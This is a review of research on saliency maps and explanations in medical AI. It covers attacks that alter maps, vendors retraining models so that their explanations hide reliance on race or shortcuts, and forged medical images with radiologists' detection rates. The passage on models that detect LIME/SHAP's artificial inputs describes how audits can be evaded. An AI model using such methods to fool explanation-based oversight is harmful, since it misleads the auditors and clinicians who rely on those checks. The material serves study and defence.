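Between x = 0 and x = 0.003, the output changes only from 0 to 0.004, but the slope changes from 11 to about −9. A map that shows the sign of the slope would switch from strong evidence for the diagnosis to strong evidence against it. On a map that shows only the size of the slope, a pixel that is bright at x = 0 would almost vanish at x = 0.0016, where the slope is 0.7.

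The function rises by about 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, so neither 11 nor −9 is a useful description of it. The gradient accurately measures the slope at one point, but that slope has little to do with why the output is high or low.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, give a general limit for a model with a single layer, f(x) = H(w · x), where w is the list of weights and H a smooth function:

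change in the gradient map ≤ (largest curvature of H) × ‖w‖² × (change in the image)

Curvature is how fast the slope changes. In the example, w is 1 and the curvature reaches 10,000, so moving x by 0.003 could change the slope by up to 30, though the actual change is 20. Without the ripple, the curvature would be zero and the heat map could not change.

Deep networks have many layers, so this formula doesn't apply to them directly, but the same explanation is widely accepted. Vadillo and colleagues report that two research groups attribute the problem to the sharply curved boundaries between a network's answers, where a small change to the input can change the gradient's direction.

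### A model built to hide what it does

The attacks described so far alter the patient's image, but someone who builds or retrains the model can make its explanations false for every patient. A vendor might do this to hide that the model relies on race or on a shortcut such as the type of scanner. A hospital that audited the model by looking at its explanations would not detect this reliance.

One target is LIME, a method that works with any model because it needs only the model's outputs. For a patient record, LIME makes many copies in which it replaces some entries with other values, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results by choosing the weights w that minimise

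Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ ]²

where the outer sum runs over the copies. In each copy z, zᵢ is 1 if entry i is unchanged and 0 if it is replaced, f(z) is the model's output, and π(z) gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. The explanation is the list of weights. If replacing the potassium result usually lowers the predicted risk by 0.2, potassium gets a weight of about 0.2.

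Many of these copies describe impossible patients, such as a six-year-old with an 80-year-old's medical history. SHAP creates similar mixtures when it fills in missing entries. A model built to deceive can therefore use one rule for real patients and a harmless one for the artificial copies, so that the explanation describes only the harmless rule. According to Babadi and Karimipour's summary, Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a program wrapped around a model can control the explanations LIME and SHAP produce.

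Retraining can also corrupt Grad-CAM, even though Grad-CAM creates no artificial patients. In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) trained networks to classify correctly while producing maps that highlight the border of the image. One task was to distinguish between real irises, diseased irises and fakes such as printed photographs and textured contact lenses. Networks with false maps were right 97.7% of the time, compared with 97.2% for networks trained to highlight the areas that people had marked as important. Accuracy tests would not reveal the manipulation.

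A map that always highlights the border would look wrong to any radiologist. Piland and colleagues chose the border as a severe test, but a vendor trying to hide a problem would prefer maps centred on the lungs. They built on earlier work by Heo and colleagues, which also included a version of the manipulation that makes the maps for one class resemble those for another.

### Misleading maps without an attacker

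Heat maps have weaknesses even without an attack. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) ran four tests on eight heat map methods using chest X-rays, and every method failed at least one.

One test measured how well the maps located a collapsed lung or pneumonia that radiologists had outlined. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every pixel inside the outline ranks above every pixel outside it. For comparison, the researchers averaged the radiologists' outlines from other patients and used that average as the map for every X-ray. They also trained networks specifically to locate the disease.

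| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best map method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average outline from other patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Worst map method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, did significantly better than the average outline. Grad-CAM roughly matched the average outline on collapsed lungs and did worse on pneumonia. Arun and colleagues conclude that hospitals that want to locate disease should use a network trained to locate it.

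A faithful map can still score low here. If a model recognises a collapsed lung by the chest drain, an accurate map will highlight the drain and miss the outline. The test with random weights gives clearer evidence against the map methods. Arun and colleagues gradually replaced the model's weights with random numbers, erasing what it had learned, and checked whether the map changed at least as much as maps of two unrelated X-rays differ. Five of the eight methods failed on collapsed lungs and two on pneumonia. XRAI, the best at locating disease, failed on both, so its maps must depend much more on the image than on the model. Grad-CAM passed on both.

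The last two tests compared maps from separately trained models. Two copies of the same network produced different maps of a collapsed lung, with a similarity between 0.18 and 0.64 depending on the method, where 1 means identical. Two copies of the network trained to locate the disease scored 0.98. For most methods, maps from a third network with a different design matched even less well. Some of this variation may be faithful to the models, since two models can reach the same answer from different evidence, but a radiologist would still notice the map change after a software update.

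#### Average anatomy

In a 2026 audit, researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad repeated the comparison with average anatomy on four newer vision-language models, which take in both images and text: MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5. On typical cases, the models' maps located disease no better than simple templates built from averages, according to the Russian trade-press article *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heat maps"). MAIRA-2 and MedGemma outperformed the templates only when the disease was in an unusual place.

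A template of typical locations is bound to do well on typical cases, so the tie there is less damaging than it sounds. The unusual cases show whether a map depends on the patient, and two of the four models passed that test. But most maps a radiologist sees will be of typical cases, where a highlight in the right place is weak evidence that the model found anything there. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) reports the same problem in mammography, where a map of typical lesion locations can outscore trained classifiers.

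Two radiologists also rated the maps for the audit and preferred MedGemma's, although MAIRA-2's overlapped better with the areas radiologists had marked. The researchers suggest in *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see* (The New Indian Express) that a broader map may help a radiologist judge how far a disease has spread. They also found that the maps located disease less well when the models were not given the diagnosis. The models may therefore choose a diagnosis first and then place the highlight to match, which would make the map a poor check on the diagnosis.

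#### What a radiologist's rating can show

In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), one radiologist graded 116 heat maps from a model that ranks chest X-rays by urgency. The top grade meant the highlight was centred on the disease, and the bottom grade meant it was on unrelated anatomy or hardware. A low grade cannot show whether the model relied on the wrong area or the map misidentified the area the model used.

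A direct test of faithfulness is to cover the highlighted areas and see whether the model's confidence falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) reports this test for seven heat-map methods on breast MRI scans. On one malignant scan shown in the paper, every method designed to explain a particular diagnosis highlighted the lesion, yet the methods' overall scores differed widely. The scores also depended on how the researchers covered an area. When they removed it from the network's calculation, Grad-CAM scored 0.34 and a random map 0.51, where lower is better. When they painted it black, the scores were 0.35 and 0.36. Black patches probably disrupt the model wherever they are, which hides the difference between a good map and a random one.

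Heat maps from detectors also need to be compared with simple baselines. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) tested heat maps from a program that recognises AI-edited images, none of them medical. The best method that produced a map for every image placed the map's peak inside the edited area 60.5% of the time, compared with 65% for a simple rule that pointed to the strongest edge in the picture. If a hospital displayed a detector's heat map as the reason for a flag, radiologists might examine the wrong part of the scan.

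### Training, smoothing and contrast

One way to address these problems is *adversarial training*, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to give the right answer anyway. This should make the model's output change less sharply around each input, since the model is trained to give the same answer for slightly altered versions of that input.

In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2021), Han, Nebelung and colleagues asked six radiologists to rate gradient maps from 0 (useless) to 5 (points clearly to the disease). The radiologists rated 100 images of each type. The final column is for a version of the network that processes genuine and attacked images with separate normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values.

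| | Standard training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The improvement is large, but the best average is only just above the middle of the scale. Standard gradient maps are also easy to beat because they look like noise. The radiologists did not rate Grad-CAM, which might have scored higher without retraining. Most importantly, the radiologists judged only whether the maps pointed to the disease. Han and colleagues showed that the retrained model's diagnoses resisted attack, but did not attack the maps.

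Adversarial training can also make a model less accurate. Han and colleagues saw this on their smaller MRI and CT datasets, and the separate layers removed most of the loss. On X-rays from another hospital group, the improved model was still slightly worse than the standard one at recognising an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse. Bhusal and colleagues found much larger losses on everyday photographs, including a fall in accuracy from 96% to 71% on one dataset.

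A second reply is smoothing. A method called SmoothGrad adds random noise to an image many times and averages the resulting gradient maps. In the ripple example, averaging the slope over random shifts with a standard deviation of 0.003 turns the 11 into 1.1 and the −9 into 0.9, both close to the function's real trend of 1.

SmoothGrad's averaging can remove small fluctuations in a network's gradient, but it cannot make the remaining gradient a good explanation. Of the methods Arun and colleagues tested, SmoothGrad produced the least agreement between maps from two copies of the same network. Its maps also located pneumonia better after the researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers.

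Bhusal and colleagues instead build the smoothing into the network by blurring its internal grids during adversarial training. In their study, 65 people found these maps more trustworthy than the alternatives. However, adversarial training made the maps change more for a given change in the model's scores, and smoothing only partly reversed this. The ordinary model did best on this measure in all six comparisons. The researchers also tested how the maps responded to random noise, which is a much weaker test than using a perturbation chosen to change them.

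#### Explaining a difference between two scores

Piland and colleagues propose a change to Grad-CAM itself. A network that chooses between two diagnoses gives each a raw score, y₁ and y₂, and turns them into a probability:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^−(y₁ − y₂))

With two possible diagnoses, the model's choice depends only on the difference between their scores, y₁ and y₂. If retraining adds the same image-dependent quantity to both, every diagnosis stays the same, but the slope of y₁ changes, and Grad-CAM uses only that slope. Contrastive Grad-CAM uses the slope of y₁ − y₂, in which the added quantity cancels out. With more than two diagnoses, it subtracts the average of the other scores from the score being explained.

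The researchers tested this on everyday photographs by retraining each network to produce false heat maps and measuring how much each kind of map changed. The average squared difference fell from 0.10 with ordinary Grad-CAM to 0.05 with the contrastive version for DenseNet, from 0.23 to 0.06 for ResNet, and from 0.25 to 0.04 for Inception. For ConvNeXt, a more recent design, it rose slightly, from 0.111 to 0.115.

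It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the contrast. Grad-CAM++, an older variant that uses a single score, moved by only 0.03 on DenseNet, 0.06 on ResNet and 0.04 on Inception, about the same as the new method or better. Piland and colleagues also report no test against an attacker who trains the model to corrupt the contrastive map. A medical model that calculates one score for a single disease, as the linear example does, has no competing score to subtract.

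All three replies concern maps based on gradients. They offer no protection against a model that deceives LIME and SHAP by recognising artificial patients.

### Models that read images and text

Vision-language models have the same problem, although the 2026 evidence for attacks on their heat maps is weaker than it first appears. Babadi and Karimipour attacked CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. A common heat map for CLIP shows how closely each patch of an image matches a phrase such as "bench". The attack shifted the map towards irrelevant areas, while no predicted probability changed by more than 0.4 percentage points on average.

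The overlap between the most highlighted patches before and after the attack was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, depending on the version of CLIP. If both maps highlighted the same number of patches, about 62% to 71% of the highlighted patches stayed the same, compared with 84% to 93% on another collection, Flickr30k. The typical map was therefore distorted but recognisable, and the striking examples in the paper are not representative of every dataset. None of the images were medical.

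Babadi and Karimipour describe the attack as practical in real systems because it needs no access to the model's parameters. But it needs the model's gradients, which outsiders can usually calculate only if the developer has published the model. Developers have published CLIP and several medical models, including MedGemma.

For chest X-rays, the more serious problem is that a system may not rely on the image, even when no one is attacking it. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested nine systems by covering the finding in an X-ray and, for comparison, an area of the same size elsewhere, usually in the mirror-image position. Covering the finding made no difference to the answers of three systems. Five used the image for only some findings, and one was unstable. A language model given only the question was about as accurate on the test as a radiologist.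 If a system answers from the wording of the question, its heat map could centre on the lung without explaining the answer.

*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tested 11 attribution methods on six models and found that they often failed to identify the evidence the models had used. The paper proposes MedFocus, which divides the X-ray into anatomical regions, intervenes on each one and measures how the answer changes. The method's highlights can still cover the right region without locating the lesion.

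An explanation based on covering part of the image has an advantage over a gradient map, because a radiologist could check it by repeating the experiment. For example, anyone with access to the model can confirm that covering the left lower lung lowers the predicted probability of pneumonia from 73% to 20%. This check would expose a map that highlighted the lung when the prediction depended on something else, but it would not reveal an attack that placed its perturbation in the left lower lung.

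## Radiologists looking for altered and synthetic images

A hospital without a detector relies on its radiologists to notice tampered images, so a detector's explained flags must improve on what radiologists can see unaided. How much they can see depends first on what the attacker changed.

### What there is to see

Radiologists can't see the noise added in some adversarial attacks, but Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) argue in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* that an expert may still catch such an attack easily, because the AI's answer doesn't match the picture. If a model reports pneumonia on an X-ray of clear lungs, a radiologist who reads the X-ray will see the error. This safeguard is weaker in borderline cases, and it disappears if nobody reads the image independently. A map of the altered pixels would add little, since they look like any others. Information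 about the file or the model could be more useful, such as a failed digital signature or a diagnosis that changes when slight noise is added.

Other attackers change the anatomy shown in an image by adding or erasing a tumour. The AI and the radiologist may then both read the altered image correctly and still be wrong about the patient. The noise test would probably miss many of these images, because a well-drawn fake tumour withstands slight noise much as a real one does. But the change is in a particular place and large enough to see, so a visual explanation can give the radiologist something to examine.

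A heat map has no particular region to highlight in an image generated from scratch, because the whole image is fake. Zhou and colleagues expect radiologists to recognise such images by comparing them with the patient's notes and earlier scans. An explanation could help by describing a feature of the whole image, such as an unnaturally straight spine, or by showing an earlier X-ray beside the suspect image.

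### Mammograms with cancer added or removed

Zhou and colleagues used mammograms from 1,284 women in Pittsburgh. They trained one image generator to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and another to remove it from mammograms of women with cancer. They trained both as generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones.

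The researchers gave the altered images to an AI they had trained to recognise breast cancer. Among the mammograms it had originally classified correctly, the alteration reversed its answer for 42 of the 44 with cancer and 209 of the 319 without, or 69.1% overall. Erasing a cancer may have worked more often than adding one because the AI already tended to answer "no cancer". It had missed 30 of the 74 cancers in the unaltered mammograms.

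Five breast radiologists then looked at 436 mammograms, half of them altered, and marked each one as real, not real or unsure. For training, they next viewed 100 examples without commentary, each showing a genuine mammogram, its altered version and the difference between the two. Finally, they judged 440 new images, half of them altered. The table shows the share of each type they identified correctly.

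| Reader's experience | Altered, before lesson | Genuine, before lesson | Altered, after lesson | Genuine, after lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |
| Average | 46% | 83% | 49% | 78% |

The lesson did not raise the radiologists' average accuracy, which stayed at 64%. They found slightly more of the altered images but recognised slightly fewer of the genuine ones. Only the reader with 12 years' experience clearly improved. The one with 13 years found more altered images but failed to recognise half of the genuine ones, and so seems to have become more suspicious rather than more skilled. Zhou and colleagues write that the four more experienced readers improved with little or no loss in recognising genuine images,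 but the results of the reader with 13 years' experience don't support this. No comparison group took both tests without the lesson, so practice or a difference between the two sets of images might also explain the changes.

The lesson's failure doesn't show that a flag with an explanation would fail. The difference images in the lesson were about as direct as a visual explanation can be, but they came from other mammograms, and the radiologists had to work out what to look for in new ones. A flag's explanation would be about the image the radiologist is reading.

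Higher resolution didn't help the readers either. Two of them also judged smaller versions of the images. Before the lesson, their overall accuracy was 77% and 61% on the smaller images, and 61% and 58% on the larger ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the larger forgeries were more convincing. The AI was about equally easy to fool at both sizes. Even the larger images had less than a third of the pixels of the original mammograms, so a forgery at full size might be easier or harder to spot.

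Looking at the images for longer did not help either. In the first mixed test, the most accurate reader spent about 7 seconds on each image, and the least accurate spent about 19.

### Lung scans before and after a warning

The mammogram readers knew they were judging whether images were real. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky and colleagues (2019) asked three radiologists to diagnose 80 lung CT scans without telling them that a program had added cancerous nodules to 30 of the scans and removed nodules from another 30.

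The altered scans fooled the radiologists in almost every reading. They reported cancer in 89 of 90 readings of the scans with added nodules, and judged that a third of these nodules needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. They found no cancer in 81 of 90 readings of the scans with nodules removed. One radiologist mentioned noise where a nodule had been, but none reported anything else abnormal. The researchers suggest inattentional blindness as an explanation, in which someone searching for one thing overlooks another in plain view.

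The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, ten of them altered. For added cancers, the attack's success rate fell from 99.2% to 70%. For removed cancers, the paper reports a fall from 95.8% to 90%. But the count before the warning, 81 of 90, is already 90%, so the warning may have made no difference for removed cancers.

A suspicious radiologist can study an added nodule, but a removed one leaves only healthy-looking tissue somewhere in the lungs, so a flag that gave the location might help most with removals. The warned radiologists also made many false reports of tampering and had little confidence in their answers. These figures are rough because they come from three radiologists and ten altered scans.

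### Synthetic X-rays

The best-known study of wholly synthetic images appeared in the journal Radiology in March 2026. Mickael Tordjman and colleagues recruited 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries. Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists* reprints the abstract, which describes three phases:

- The radiologists rated the quality of 154 X-rays of various body parts and gave diagnoses, without knowing the study's purpose. GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, had generated half of the images. Seven of the 17 radiologists (41%) spontaneously identified AI-generated X-rays in the set.
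- After learning the purpose, they classified X-rays as real or generated, with an average accuracy of 75%.
- They did the same for 110 chest X-rays, half of them from RoentGen, a generator built for chest X-rays. Average accuracy was 70%.

Individual radiologists' accuracy on the GPT-4o images ranged from 58% to 92%. Years of experience made no measurable difference, but specialists in bones and joints did better than other radiologists. This may be because they know better what a real fracture looks like, as several of the visible signs were in the bones. According to the press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which publishes the journal, the fakes tended to have overly smooth bones, very straight spines, unusually symmetrical lungs and uniform blood vessels. Fractures looked too clean and often affected only one side of the bone. According to the abstract,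 the fakes also had uniform grain and slightly unnatural soft tissue.

A radiologist could check any of these signs, so they would suit a flag that comes with an explanation. But the signs are typical of particular generators, and images from a newer one may not show them.

On the same test with the GPT-4o images, GPT-4o scored 85%, GPT-5 83%, Llama 4 Maverick 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% (57% in the press release). The two OpenAI models may have had an advantage in recognising images from an OpenAI generator. All four AI models are at least a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

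The abstract gives the radiologists' accuracy but not their false-alarm rate. Two later studies report missed fakes and false alarms separately. Cronshaw and Williams, at the University of Edinburgh, showed 20 synthetic and 10 real images to 182 radiologists, who identified 75.0% of the synthetic images and 83.4% of the real ones, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*. They misjudged about one real image in six, although ten images are too few for a firm estimate. Only 24% recognised the most convincing fake, a head CT scan. Experience again made no difference, and a relevant specialism raised accuracy only from 76.9% to 80.7%.

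*Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used newer image generators from OpenAI and Google. Four radiologists judged 320 real X-rays showing disease and 1,280 synthetic ones. They caught 45% of the synthetic X-rays and wrongly called 7.6% of the real ones synthetic.

The radiologists caught 56% of the images generated from a written description alone, but only 34% of those generated from a description and a real, normal X-ray. The real X-ray supplies believable anatomy and grain, so the generator mainly has to add the disease. A patient could do this with their own X-ray to support a false insurance claim, and comparison with earlier scans might not expose the fraud because the anatomy would match.

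Performance on these edited X-rays also varied widely between radiologists. Going by the paper's counts, one caught 51% of them and another only 12%.

### From 41% to 75%

Tordjman's two detection figures, 41% before radiologists were warned about fakes and 75% after, measure different things and can't be compared directly. The first is the share of radiologists who noticed that the set contained any fakes, and the second is the share of images they classified correctly. A radiologist who recognised a few of the 77 fakes could count as a success in the first phase, while guessing on every image in the second would give a score of about 50%. The 41% is also imprecise, since with 17 radiologists the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 22% and 64%.

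Even with a common measure, the comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of the warning, because the task also changed from rating and diagnosing X-rays to sorting real ones from fakes. The same radiologists did both tasks, apparently on the same 154 images, so they had seen each image before the second task. A controlled test would randomly assign radiologists to receive a warning or not, give both groups the same images and task, and record a judgment on every image.

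The results suggest that many radiologists don't consider whether an image is genuine until someone raises the question. A warning alone can prompt them to consider it, but it doesn't show them what a fake looks like and may make them doubt genuine images. Before their first mixed test, the readers in Zhou and colleagues' study judged 100 mammograms without knowing that all were genuine. Just having "not real" as a possible answer led them to reject between 5% and 45% of the images.

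An experiment with members of the public had a similar result. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, researchers told viewers that at least one of five videos of the actor Tom Cruise was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked out the single fake. Of those who chose just one video, 39% chose the fake, better than the 20% expected from guessing, but 61% mistook a genuine video for it.

A flag on a particular image gives more information than a general warning, but its value depends on how the radiologist then judges the image. In the earlier example of 10,000 scans, the noise test flagged 95 altered scans and 297 genuine ones. If radiologists judged the flagged images as well as Wang and colleagues' readers judged the edited X-rays, they would clear about 274 of the 297 false alarms. They would also dismiss 63 of the 95 correct flags, because those images would look real to them.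 Radiologists would probably be more suspicious of a flagged image than this calculation assumes, so they would accept more of the correct flags but also more of the false ones.

A comparison image may be more useful than a warning. Wang and colleagues showed readers each edited X-ray they had missed beside a real X-ray of the same disease. The readers correctly identified the fake 82% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so they probably recognised about 63% of the fakes and guessed the rest. They also knew that one image in every pair was fake, which a radiologist in a hospital would not know.

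### Pointing to the altered spot

Two detectors from 2026 try to show where someone has changed the anatomy. *HexMIL* (Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) presents one for CT scans. The detector divides each slice into small patches and gives each patch a weight, α, for how much it counts within the slice. It then gives each slice a weight, β, for how much it counts within the scan. Its map shows α × β for each patch, so a patch with a weight of 0.3 in a slice with a weight of 0.4 has a value of 0.12.

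These weights are part of the calculation that produces the verdict, whereas Grad-CAM explains a prediction afterwards. Pontorno and colleagues therefore call the map faithful. The map accurately shows how much each patch counted, but a high weight doesn't show whether the patch made the scan look more tampered or more genuine.

The researchers trained the detector on forgeries from one program and tested it on forgeries from others. Its average AUC was 0.92, and the brightest point on the map fell inside the altered region 71% of the time. In the other 29% of cases, a radiologist who looks at the wrong spot and sees ordinary tissue may dismiss a correct flag. The scans came from a single collection of chest CTs, so the detector's accuracy on other scans is unknown.

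One variant of the detector shows why developers need to test the map separately from the verdict. It used a different type of attention, which mixes information from all the patches before weighting them. Its AUC was slightly higher, at 0.935, but its map pointed to the right place only 6% of the time.

*MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) adds written reasons to its verdicts on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina. The system draws a box around the suspicious area and describes what is wrong there before giving a verdict. The reasons follow guidelines from medical experts and cover image texture, anatomy and the logic of the disease. For example, the system might report that a brain tumour has caused none of the swelling or displacement that a real one would, which a radiologist can check without any knowledge of AI.

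The verdicts were 99.2% accurate, and 93.9% when the researchers left four of the ten image-editing programs out of the training data. The boxes were much less precise. Their average overlap with the true boxes was only 0.31, on the measure Zhang and colleagues used for heat maps. The training method may contribute to this, because it rewards covering the altered area but doesn't directly penalise oversized boxes.

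Without the box, the system was just as accurate, but the score for its explanations fell from 90 to 54 out of 100. A detector can evidently classify an image correctly and still give unfounded reasons. The explanation scores call for caution because they came from an AI model rather than radiologists, and a second AI model gave the full system 74 instead of 90. Neither *MedForge* nor *HexMIL* includes radiologists in its main experiments, so it is unknown whether a box or a map would help them catch forgeries they miss unaided.

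## How explanations change clinicians' response to wrong AI advice

Clinicians are more likely to see an explanation of a diagnosis than of a warning. Several experiments have tested whether explaining a diagnosis helps clinicians notice that it is wrong. The researchers wrote the wrong advice themselves, trained a model to give it, or picked cases that a model had misread. None of these experiments used tampered inputs or a detector.

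The results apply best to attacks that no detector has caught, where the clinician, like the participants, receives a wrong answer with no warning and has to notice the error unaided. They apply less well to flagged inputs, because a flag gives the clinician a reason to doubt the answer from the start. Even for undetected attacks, the results may overstate how well clinicians would do. An attacker can keep a heat map looking normal. The participants also received wrong advice in roughly a sixth to a half of their cases, and a doctor who sees an altered scan once in a career may be much less alert than they were.

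### Heat maps that pointed at the bones

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic transparent enough for clinicians to review. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether clinicians catch a model's errors when they can review its logic. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read cases of acute respiratory failure that included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

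Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI and six with an AI's estimates for the three diseases. The estimates came from an ordinary model for three of the six and from a deliberately biased model for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the estimates and 231 to see the estimates alone.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The clinicians had a fair chance of spotting the problem because the maps showed the evidence the model had used, and doctors can tell without any knowledge of AI that a collarbone is not evidence of pneumonia.

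| Advice | Accuracy | Change from baseline in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 73.0% | – |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The interval for the baseline itself runs from 68.3% to 77.8%, and the other accuracies are the baseline plus the change.

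The heat maps offset an estimated fifth of the harm, but the estimate is imprecise. Jabbour and colleagues found a difference of 2.3 points between the two biased arms, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps might have made matters slightly worse or recovered more than half the loss. They are very unlikely to have recovered all of it, because clinicians who saw the maps still did clearly worse than they had with no AI.

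Accuracy was only slightly higher with heat maps for both models, so the maps didn't help much, but there is no sign that they made clinicians more credulous. Jabbour thinks clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating as well as the explanation itself. For example, a clinician who mistakes the colour over the ribs for clutter will not conclude that the model is estimating the patient's age.

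### Wrong advice with plausible reasons

Clinicians might find a wrong diagnosis even harder to reject when the reasons for it look sound. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave chest X-rays and short patient histories to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Every participant diagnosed the same eight patients, with correct advice for six and wrong advice for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each piece of advice included findings and a diagnosis. For the wrong diagnoses, the researchers supplied plausible findings that would have supported them if true.

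Radiologists' accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with correct advice, and the other physicians' was about 38 points lower. Attributing the advice to the AI rather than the radiologist made no measurable difference.

Among the radiologists, 28% rejected both pieces of wrong advice, 28% rejected neither and the rest rejected one, so they rejected about half of the wrong advice overall. The same calculation gives about 38% for the other physicians. Gaube and colleagues call doctors who accepted both pieces "susceptible", but two cases per person are too few to identify a type of doctor. If each radiologist had a 50% chance of rejecting each piece, about a quarter would reject both and about a quarter would reject neither, close to the observed 28% for each.

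The rejection rates also overstate how many patients got the right diagnosis, because the researchers counted any disagreement with wrong advice as correct, even if the doctor's own diagnosis was also wrong. Every suggested diagnosis came with supporting findings, so the experiment cannot show how much those findings added to the harm. Two of the cases where wrong advice did the most damage involved parts of the X-ray where doctors often miss disease, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. An attacker who could choose which scans to alter might well choose ones like these.

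### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

Physicians rejected far more wrong advice in a mock intensive-care ward at Imperial College London. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 physicians to treat six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each patient was a mannequin with a vital-signs monitor and a paper chart, and a member of the research team played the nurse. The physician chose hourly doses of fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI's recommendation on a screen and could revise the doses.

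The researchers made up all the recommendations. Four were safe, and two involved extreme over- or underdosing. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out. The abstract's figure of 92% includes cases in which they asked for a senior opinion instead.

The clinicians would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. At these rates, if one recommendation in 100 were unsafe, about 3% of the recommendations they stopped would be unsafe. Stopping a safe dose isn't always a mistake, though, because nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient with sepsis.

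Unsafe advice could still influence treatment. Noradrenaline doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe recommendations, compared with 0.01 after safe ones. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion. The nurse also tried to persuade each physician to let the recommendation go ahead in one of the two unsafe cases, and succeeded with two junior doctors.

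The screen showed four explanations at once: a description of how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, the predicted change in the risk of death, the five most important patient measurements, and three influential cases from the training data. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the physicians looked. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) counted fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. The AI screen received an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, but almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation. The explanations received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the study was too small to confirm this difference.

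The physicians did not look back at the chart or the monitor any more often after unsafe advice either. They may have seen the danger without an explanation, by comparing the recommended dose with the one they had just chosen. But every physician saw the explanations, so the study cannot rule out that they would have done worse without them. In an earlier prescribing experiment by the same group, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, adding an explanation did not significantly increase how closely doctors followed the AI. The researchers also cite a study of psychiatric prescribing in which explanations did not protect doctors from deliberately poor recommendations.

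### Lay users and physicians looking at skin

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes a study of AI advice on skin disease published in Nature Medicine in August 2026. When the AI was wrong, written explanations were associated with a drop of about 21% in lay people's accuracy, while physicians' accuracy held steady. The preprint by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, gives the details.

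The study's 623 lay participants judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them. Everyone saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, others saw similar photographs with the same diagnosis, and others read an explanation written by the language model GPT-4V. The table shows the change in participants' accuracy with the AI's help, in percentage points.

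| Explanation | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

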